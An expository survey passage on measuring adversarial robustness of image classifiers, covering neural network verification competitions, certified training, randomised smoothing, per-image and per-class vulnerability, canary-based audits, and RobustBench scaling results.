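It won again in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. The runner-up, vibecheck, came from a Stony Brook University team that built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The competition's networks give an idea of the sizes that verifiers now attempt:

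- Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes) have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and tools get 100 seconds per image.
- Small vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters, and the budget is only 1/255.
- An ImageNet network has 138 million parameters, but there are only 18 problems for it, and some let the attacker change a single pixel.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a smaller perturbation budget leaves fewer neurons that could be either active or inactive, and some training methods make networks easier to verify.

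### The gap between certified and attack-based accuracy

Certified training optimises the propagated bounds so that the trained network is easy to verify. For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained several such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows results for four of these networks in percent, with perturbation budgets in the ℓ∞ norm.

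| Data and budget | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the leading adversarially trained network in *VanillaBench* scored 75.28% under attack, about 40 points more than the 35.49% certified for a different network. Weak proofs seem to explain little of this gap, because the verifier timed out and left the result undecided on only 1.34% of the images. The certified network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%, far below the attack-based estimate for the other network.

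Most of the gap therefore seems to come from making a network easy to verify. Doing so also lowers clean accuracy, which is 57.19% for the easily verified network and 93.6% for the other. The 75.28% figure is still only an upper bound, but a drastic overestimate is less likely for networks of this kind, because different kinds of attack gave similar results on the adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's comparison.

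At 2/255, the verifier's imprecision is a larger part of the problem. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the narrower network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size or design by changing how they classify. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The majority answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

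r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula follows from another Lipschitz bound. For any network, averaging over Gaussian noise makes the class probabilities change slowly as the image changes. Moving the image by r changes Φ⁻¹ of each probability by at most r/σ. In the example, a move of 0.64 can lower this value from 1.28 to 0 for the top class and raise it from −1.28 to 0 for the second class. Both classes are then at 50%, and the majority could change only beyond that point.

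Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a deep network, so testers estimate them by sampling. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, explains that they use a lower confidence bound for pA and an upper one for pB. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Larger radii need many more samples. If every noisy copy gets the same label and σ = 0.5, then at 99.9% confidence 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 1.23 and 100,000 copies certify about 1.91. Using a hundred times as many copies therefore extends the radius by only about half.

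The network must also recognise very noisy images, which takes special training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5. Earlier methods certified 10% to 13% of images for networks trained without noise, about what guessing among ten classes would give, and 56% to 70% for networks trained with noise. The paper's method certified 84.3% and ran almost ten times faster than standard smoothing. It gets this speed by treating the network as linear near each image, so its guarantee seems to depend on how accurate that approximation is, whereas standard smoothing doesn't need the approximation.

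### Probabilistic robustness

In the smoothing example, the original network gave the winning label to 90% of the noisy copies. Smoothing uses that figure to certify a different classifier, the majority vote. For the original network, and assuming that the label is correct, the 90% is a measure in its own right. It is the network's probabilistic robustness at that image, defined as

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from a chosen distribution.

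The chance that a random perturbation causes an error is one minus this value. Such errors matter for a camera with a noisy sensor, where no attacker chooses the perturbation. The value depends on the assumed distribution of perturbations, and testers rarely know the real one. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore take the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of distributions whose perturbations stay within the budget.

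They proved that this minimum lies between ordinary probabilistic robustness and robust accuracy. It can't exceed the value for any single distribution in the set, and it can't fall below robust accuracy because an image that no perturbation can break is robust under every distribution. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, one of them can produce the worst case, and the minimum equals robust accuracy.

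To estimate the minimum, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to generate harmful noise by setting the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians. Samples from the mixture are coarse patterns, which the method smoothly enlarges to the image's size and squeezes into the budget. They trained the network to lower the classifier's margins on the training images, then counted the classifier's correct answers on new images with freshly sampled noise. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and include only images that it classified correctly without noise.

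| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness | How often is the answer right under uniform noise? | 99.30% |
| Non-parametric version | How often is it right under the most harmful noise distribution? | 86.51% |
| Robust accuracy (10-step PGD) | For what share of images does the attack fail? | 6.33% |

The 86.51% is the lowest of four estimates, which differ in what the generated noise could depend on. It came from noise that could depend only on the label. Noise that could depend only on the image gave 95.01%, higher than the 91.10% for noise that depended on neither. The true minimums can't be in that order, because a generator given the image could ignore it and do at least as well as one given neither input. Training evidently failed to find more harmful distributions. In practice, the estimate has the same weakness as an attack, because a better search could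 lower it, although Wang and colleagues call their measure conservative.

The measures can give very different results because random noise rarely produces the perturbations that an attacker can find. At 16/255, the ResNet-18 had 97% accuracy under uniform noise and 0% under AutoAttack. High certified accuracy guarantees good results on all the other measures at the same budget, but high probabilistic robustness is almost no evidence of robustness to attacks.

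Probabilistic robustness can also hide differences between images. An average of 99.30% could mean that every image fails in 0.7% of trials, or that 0.7% of images always fail and the rest never do.

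## How vulnerability varies between inputs

For a given image and budget, a robustness test shows only whether some perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify the image. The minimal adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, is continuous. An image at a distance of 7.9/255 and one at 0.1/255 both fail at a budget of 8/255, although the first needs a perturbation 79 times as large.

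### The robustness–perturbation curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the robustness–perturbation curve as the share of test inputs whose distance exceeds ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of inputs).

Here d(x) is the minimal adversarial distance, which is zero for an input the network already gets wrong. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows.

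Suppose a model classifies five test images correctly, and their distances are 0.5, 1, 2, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255.

| Budget (in 1/255) | Distances of the images that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 1, 2, 6, 12 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2, 6, 12 | 60% |
| 4 | 6, 12 | 40% |
| 8 | 12 | 20% |
| 12 | none | 0% |

The same model is 60% robust at a budget of 1.5 and 20% robust at a budget of 8. The drop between two budgets is the share of images whose distances lie between them, which is 40% here. The average distance is 4.3, but three of the five images fail at a budget of 4.3.

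For a real network, a curve measured with minimum-norm attacks lies on or above the true curve, and a curve computed with a verifier lies on or below it.

### How widely the distances spread

The most exact measurements come from small networks that a verifier can handle. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) examined 12 ordinarily trained networks for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They used 100 training images and 100 test images. For each image that a network classified correctly, they searched in steps of 0.002, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, for the largest perturbation budget at which a verifier could still prove that the classification would not change.

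The size of the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification varied widely between images, even within a single network. In the network with the highest median, 7% of the correctly classified training images failed at a perturbation of 0.012 or less, another 27% failed between 0.012 and 0.04, and the remaining 66% withstood perturbations of up to 0.04. Training images were about as fragile as test images, and the two distributions did not differ significantly in any of the 12 networks. Training on an image apparently does little to move the decision boundary away from it.

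The shape of the distribution is less certain. Bosman and colleagues found that the distances for 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve and a few images are far more robust than the rest. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) tested approximate distances against a symmetric bell curve, which fitted 25 networks but not nine others. In both studies, a fit means only that a statistical test didn't reject the proposed shape. With at most 100 images per sample, as in the 2025 study, such a test can easily miss a moderate departure, so neither shape is a safe basis for estimating how many extremely fragile images a network has.

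On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy together show roughly how vulnerability varies between images. The table compares the standard WideResNet that Salvatore and colleagues examined with two adversarially trained networks from *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024). The figures are percentages of test images, and distances are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Network | Already wrong | Fails within 8/255 | Survives 8/255 |
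|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 5.22 | 94.78 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (2018 method) | 18.15 | 44.94 | 36.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training (2023 method) | 7.84 | 24.43 | 67.73 |

Perturbations within a budget of 8/255 can make the ordinary network misclassify every image. After adversarial training, many images require a larger perturbation, but a large minority remain vulnerable within that budget. It is therefore much more useful to ask which images are fragile in the adversarially trained network.

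When Bosman and colleagues retrained fully connected digit classifiers with adversarial training, distances to adversarial examples rose across the whole distribution, not just for the weakest images. They couldn't establish the same for CIFAR-10, because on an adversarially trained network the verifier could not settle any query for more than half of the images.

### Predicting an image's distance

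Running a strong attack on every new image takes a lot of computation. The linear approximation behind DeepFool gives a faster estimate of an image's distance to the decision boundary, which is the logit margin divided by the size of its gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, that size is the sum of the absolute gradient values. An image with a margin of 2 and a gradient of size 100 has an estimated distance of 0.02, or about 5/255. An image with a margin of 4 and a gradient of size 400 has an estimated distance of only 0.01, so the estimate places it closer to the boundary despite its larger margin.

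Both parts of the ratio matter in principle. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that a network's average gradient size tracked its vulnerability very closely. Within a single adversarially trained network, however, the margin alone is a good guide to which inputs are vulnerable. Ngnawé and colleagues took 32 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks and used a minimum-norm attack to estimate how far each of the 10,000 test images was from the decision boundary in each network. They then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by margin.

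They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, so the margin ordered about 84% to 92% of pairs correctly. Dividing by the gradient could correct at most the remaining 8% to 16%.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the margin ranks inputs by vulnerability when a network's internal features preserve distances between images up to a constant factor. The gradient would then have about the same size everywhere, so dividing the margin by that size wouldn't change the ranking.

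The two exceptions, with τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, were networks trained to increase the distances directly. Adding a small extra network, trained on 5,000 images with known distances, raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, which shows that the original networks' internal features still held much of the missing information.

The difference matters for flagging fragile images during use. On the 2018-method network in the table above, a margin threshold that catches 95% of the images with distances below 8/255 wrongly flags 23% of the others. On each of the two exceptions, such a threshold wrongly flags about 83%, which makes it nearly useless. The exceptions weren't especially weak networks, since one had a robust accuracy of 63.89%. A tester therefore has to check the correlation for each network before relying on the margin.

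Raina and Gales (2023) found in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* that a similar shortcut, using a network's confidence (the probability it gives to its answer), identified fragile images less well than a small trained detector did. But they studied networks with ordinary training and measured distances with a single-step attack, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

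### Whether networks agree on which images are fragile

How fragile an image is depends partly on the image and partly on the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same images by distance in each of their 12 networks trained on digits. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

A correlation of 0.39 means that the ranks in one network account for only about 15% of the variation in another's ranks. Measurement error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the verifier determined nearly all the distances to within one step of the search. On test images, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.72 across pairs of networks, and networks with similar designs tended to agree more.

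Agreement was higher on training images than on test images for almost every pair of networks. For one pair, it was 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images. Training on the same data seems to make networks place their boundaries similarly around those images, and this similarity seems to carry over only partly to new ones.

*Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reported that a few images were sensitive to nearly any attack on any model, while others were sensitive only on one model. Raina and Gales call an image universally attackable if its distance is below a strict threshold in every network considered. Adding networks can only shrink the set of universally attackable images, so its size depends on the choice of networks as well as on the images.

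### Differences between classes

Fragile images are also spread unevenly across classes. *GF-Score* (2026), which evaluates robustness class by class, credits Benz and colleagues with first documenting this in 2021. They found that an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy could differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. A network with an overall robust accuracy of 50% could therefore score 65% on one class and 35% on another.

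Xu and colleagues called this the "robust fairness" problem in the same year. Their remedy, Fair Robust Learning, limits how far classes may differ. According to *FERD* (2025), when a class exceeds the limits during training, that method gives its images more weight or changes the margin the network must achieve on them.

Later methods mostly adjust the same two things. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several. One trains for robustness on the worst class instead of the average, and another shifts robustness between similar classes. A third also takes into account which wrong class an attack tends to produce, because some classes are the wrong answer far more often than others. Evening out robustness across classes often conflicts with keeping the average high.

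Differences in vulnerability between classes don't depend on adversarial training or on weak attacks. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared verified distances across classes for MNIST classifiers and found significant differences in most cases.

### An audit that looks for the worst cases

A robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255 does not show how small a perturbation is enough to break the other 10% of inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to expose such weak points. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and check whether the trained model reveals them.

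A canary in this audit is a training image with a deliberately wrong label. The procedure on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

1. Train a reference network on the original data. For each correctly classified training image, compute the margin m between the true class and the runner-up, and then the score m − ε‖∇m‖₁. This is the lowest margin that the straight-line approximation predicts within the budget.
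2. Take the 500 images with the lowest scores, which is 1% of the training set, and relabel each one as its runner-up class.
3. Train the network to be audited on the altered data, and keep only the canaries that it classifies with the false label.
4. Attack each of these with 20 steps of PGD aimed at the true label, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

If the attack restores the true label, it has recovered the canary. The smaller the budget the attack needs, the more severe the failure. Jung and Szyller report severity separately from coverage, the share of canaries that fail, because an audit might find a few very severe failures or many mild ones.

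The researchers tested standard adversarial training and two variants. TRADES balances clean accuracy against the stability of the network's answers, and MART puts more emphasis on misclassified examples. The table gives percentages at a perturbation size of 8/255. Ordinary attack success is the share of correctly classified test images that an attack could make the network misclassify.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered |
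|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 51.31 | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 |
| MART | 52.72 | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 |
| TRADES | 49.79 | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 |

Under standard adversarial training, the attack recovered 61.13% of the learned canaries with perturbations of up to 4/255. The three networks have similar robust accuracies, yet their recovery rates differ by up to 27 percentage points. Jung and Szyller conclude that ordinary tests miss systematic weaknesses.

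That conclusion is probably too strong. An ordinary attack pushes an image away from its true class, whereas a recovery pushes a mislabelled image back towards it, which should be easier because the model has also trained on thousands of correctly labelled images of that class. In the paper's own comparison, when the researchers chose both the images and the false labels at random, standard adversarial training learned only 15 of the 500 canaries, but the attack recovered 12 of those 15. This 80% rate, reached without any search for fragile images, suggests that much of the gap comes from the false labels.

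Comparing defences by recovery rate also requires care, because a low rate means that the network's wrong answers are stable, which is hardly desirable. The rates are noisy too, and for standard adversarial training they ranged from 76% to 91% as the share of canaries varied from 1% to 5%, with no clear pattern. The rates for TRADES stayed below that range, but those for MART overlapped with it.

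The audit more convincingly shows that local robustness can be very poor while the average barely changes. On a network with randomised smoothing, ordinary images had an average certified radius of 0.449 in the ℓ2 norm, while canaries averaged only 0.061. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training, the averages were 0.0459 and 0.0090 in ℓ∞. The weaker guarantees for canaries still held, as no attack recovered a canary within its certified radius.

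### Training that weights images by distance

If some images lie much closer to the boundary than others, it seems sensible to concentrate training on the closer ones. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, does this by weighting each image's adversarial loss. After an initial period with equal weights, images near the boundary get larger weights than images far from it.

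GAIRAT estimates an input's distance from the decision boundary by counting how many PGD steps it takes to change the network's answer. This adds little computation because adversarial training already runs PGD, but the count depends on the attack's path as well as the distance. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example of an image that was classed as robust by its step count, even though PGD with a different loss changed the network's answer at the fifteenth step. The paper instead proposes weights based on the gaps between class probabilities.

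GAIRAT's reported gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was seven points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) retested the method by multiplying the logits by ten during the attack, which changes the gradients but not the network's predictions. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

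| Training | 20-step PGD | Same attack, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

The lower figure in each row is the better estimate, and by those figures GAIRAT is about three points worse than the method it was meant to improve. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to subtle gradient masking caused by the reweighted loss. A PGD attack with 200 small steps had not revealed this masking. The network kept some real robustness, and the result doesn't rule out a better weighting scheme.

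## How vulnerability varies between models

Networks differ in vulnerability as widely as images do. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks and one ordinary network for comparison. At the standard budget of 8/255, their robust accuracies range from 0% to 73.71%. The network with the highest robust accuracy comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was trained on 300 million generated images.

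| Training | Architecture | Year | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | – | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-34-10 | 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial, extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Adversarial, extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Adversarial, 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
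| Adversarial, 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The networks in the first and third rows have the same architecture, so the gap of nearly 60 points between them comes from training. Progress has slowed, with the best score rising by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by about 8 points over the next four years. The newest networks in the table date from 2024. Four of the 98 defences on the leaderboard score below 2%, so being listed does not guarantee that a defence works well.

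*VanillaBench* ranks a different network first, at 75.28%, because it uses only the AutoAttack results. Amini and colleagues made that network by adding a step called MeanSparse to Bartoldson's. The step replaces feature values close to their average with the average, so an attack has no gradient to follow there. An attack that uses a smooth approximation of this step lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

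The same thing happened with two other networks. On another CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the score fell to 68.94% under the better attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench gives 42.66% for the original network, while the modified network's score fell from 44.78% to 42.25% under the better attack. MeanSparse therefore seems to have improved the test scores without making the networks more robust.

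### Larger networks and more data

Some groups of networks on the leaderboard share a training method, which helps separate the effects of size and data. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained three networks with the same 100 million generated images. The smallest, a variant of ResNet-18, reached 58.50% robust accuracy, while a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. A year earlier, the same group trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs. The extra data raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

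Bartoldson and colleagues turned such comparisons into a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from generators of varying quality, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero for a perfect match. One version of the law is

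L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

B′ = B·(1 + FID)^ζ,  E′ = E·(1 + FID)^η.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. The loss L combines errors on clean and attacked images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E′. Better images can lower E′, but not below E.

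The law also gives the best way to divide computing between network size and training images. The best network size grows as the 0.48 power of the amount of computing and the best number of images as the 0.52 power, so with 100 times as much computing, the network should have about 9 times the parameters and train on 11 times the images. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

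The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would classify the attacked images about that accurately, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match them. That would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. Their own best network was trained with a little over 10²¹ operations.

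The estimate of 10³⁰ is very uncertain because it extrapolates across nearly eight orders of magnitude from experiments that together used somewhat more than 10²² operations. It also assumes one family of architectures and one training method, and a better method could change every constant in the formula. The more dependable finding is that the methods of 2024 gained little from each additional unit of computing.

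### Images that no longer fit their labels

A limit below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check this, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. They saw the perturbed versions before the clean ones and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high.

On average, people labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly. If they also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly seemed to show a different class.

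That 10% is probably too high. The judges' accuracy was only about a quarter lower on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, so roughly a third of their mistakes would have occurred without any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues also applied a stricter test for invalidity, which counted an image as valid if two of four judges (three people and the AI model GPT-4) labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence. It found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three human judges and they knew the purpose of the study, but some of the images do seem to have changed their meaning within the standard budget.

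Removing invalid images leaves the gap between people and the best network at about 17 points. The network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The close match between the human score and the limit of the scaling law may be partly a coincidence, because the limit describes networks under attacks designed against them, whereas the people saw images designed to fool a network.

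For the same reason, GPT-4's result is a poor measure of its vulnerability. It labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly, fewer than the people did, but nobody had computed the perturbations against GPT-4. An attack on the model itself could have lowered its accuracy further.

### Scale on ImageNet

On ImageNet, where the standard budget is 4/255, the leading network in *VanillaBench* has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. It also uses the MeanSparse step, and its robust accuracy was again measured with AutoAttack alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports similar figures of 79.7% and 62.3% for a Swin-L, a type of vision transformer, but does not mention the MeanSparse step.

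Much larger training runs have done better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g/14, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, on more than a billion images from the web. It reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so they trained the network to match each perturbed image to its caption.

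Full adversarial training at this scale would have taken about 20 times as much compute as the AdvXL method, which trains the network in two stages. The first stage, which makes up most of the training, uses small versions of the images, perturbed with only one or two attack steps. The short second stage uses full-sized images and three-step attacks.

Wang and colleagues also varied network size and data separately. They tested transformers of increasing size (ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H) using 20-step PGD at 4/255, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

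| Network | Training images available | Training length | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million | standard | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | standard | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | standard | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | 13 million | standard | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | 13 million | about 3 times | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | 13 million | about 3 times | 79.0 | 60.5 |
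| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | about 20 times | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy with 1.3 million training images, but 2.2 points with 13 million. Larger networks apparently need more varied data before their size helps. More varied images also added 1.4 points for ViT-L when the length of training stayed the same.

Scale could still bring large gains on ImageNet in 2024. Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter network used about 12 times as much computing as the previous record holder and gained 11.4 points, and they saw no sign of levelling off. This is consistent with the 90% limit that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, because the network's 71% is still well below it and the two tests use different images and perturbation budgets.

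### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unperturbed images than ordinary networks do. *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinary ones. The table below gives the average gap, in percentage points, to the best ordinary network on the same data and to an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. The second comparison covers the 90 robust networks for which such a match was available.

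| Test | Networks | Mean clean (%) | Mean robust (%) | Gap to best | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one exaggerates how much robustness reduces clean accuracy, because the ordinary network may also have a better architecture or more training data. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer, and gives an average drop of 4 to 14 points. The drop still depends on how well the ordinary network was trained. For the WideResNet-28-10, *VanillaBench* uses a clean accuracy of 96.0% for the ordinary network, while the one on RobustBench has 94.78%. The most robust network with this architecture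 has 92.16%, so the drop is either 3.8 or 2.6 points.

The most robust networks tend to lose less clean accuracy than average. The ten with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points above the mean for all 98. On ImageNet, the top ten have a mean of 77.94%, almost five points above the overall mean. More data and larger networks have raised both clean and robust accuracy, though a robust network usually still has lower clean accuracy than an ordinary one of the same design.

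Combining networks can recover some of the lost accuracy. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, and reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. It has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network listed there, and its robust accuracy is less than six percentage points below the record.

### Comparing whole curves

Ranking networks at one perturbation budget can hide how quickly each one fails as perturbations grow, so Scionis and colleagues compared the full robustness–perturbation curves of 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They measured the curves in four norms, with 1,000 images for each network and norm.

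Like Cinà and colleagues in *AttackBench*, Scionis and colleagues kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, using seven minimum-norm attacks. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Running every attack at full length on every image would take too long, so they used a selection procedure to build smaller combinations. It started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever one brought the estimate closest to the frontier per added query. They chose the combinations on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13.

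With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations had average optimality scores between 98.9% and 99.6% on those 13 networks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, where 100% means reaching the frontier. They were stronger than AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budgets, where they gave robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points and used at most about 6,700 queries. The new method is therefore mainly useful for measuring whole curves and for the ℓ0 norm, which AutoAttack doesn't cover. All seven attacks follow gradients, so the method can overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks them.

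To compare defences, Scionis and colleagues defined a second frontier, the defence frontier, which takes for each image the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves. Suppose two networks, A and B, classify three images correctly, with the following distances.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 90% |
| Network B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 75% |
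| Defence frontier | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6.67 | 100% |

At a budget of 3, network B is more robust, because all three of its images withstand the attack and only two of network A's do. At a budget of 8, one of A's images still withstands it and none of B's do. The Defense Optimality Index takes all budgets into account by dividing the area under a network's curve by the area under the defence frontier. Each image counts towards the curve until the budget reaches its distance, so the area under the curve is the average distance. Network A therefore scores 6/6.67, or 90%.

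All networks in a comparison share the same frontier, so the index ranks them in the same order as their average distances. This ranking doesn't require choosing a perturbation budget, but it gives large perturbations as much weight as small ones. An image that withstands a very large perturbation can raise the index even if the perturbation makes it unrecognisable to people.

The ranking of networks by robustness changed with the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2 perturbations, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ perturbations.

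One study reported only a single pair of networks whose ranking by robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm reversed beyond the standard budget. On ImageNet at 4/255, a network by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues had 54.1% robust accuracy and one by Chen and colleagues had 45.3%. The second network loses accuracy more slowly as the budget grows and eventually overtakes the first, so their index values are almost equal, at 75.0% and 74.1%.

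There may be more such pairs. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues has the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, compared with 83.8% for one by Cui and colleagues. At a budget of 8/255, however, the Gowal network is slightly less robust (66.7% against 67.9%), so it is presumably more robust at larger budgets.

### Robustness in one norm and in others

A network trained to withstand perturbations in one norm can remain very vulnerable in another. The next table gives robust accuracies, in percent, from Scionis and colleagues for five CIFAR-10 networks, with the perturbation budget at the top of each column. The first two networks are the closest comparison because both are ResNet-18s from the same paper by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli.

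| Norm used in training | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| ℓ2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| ℓ1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
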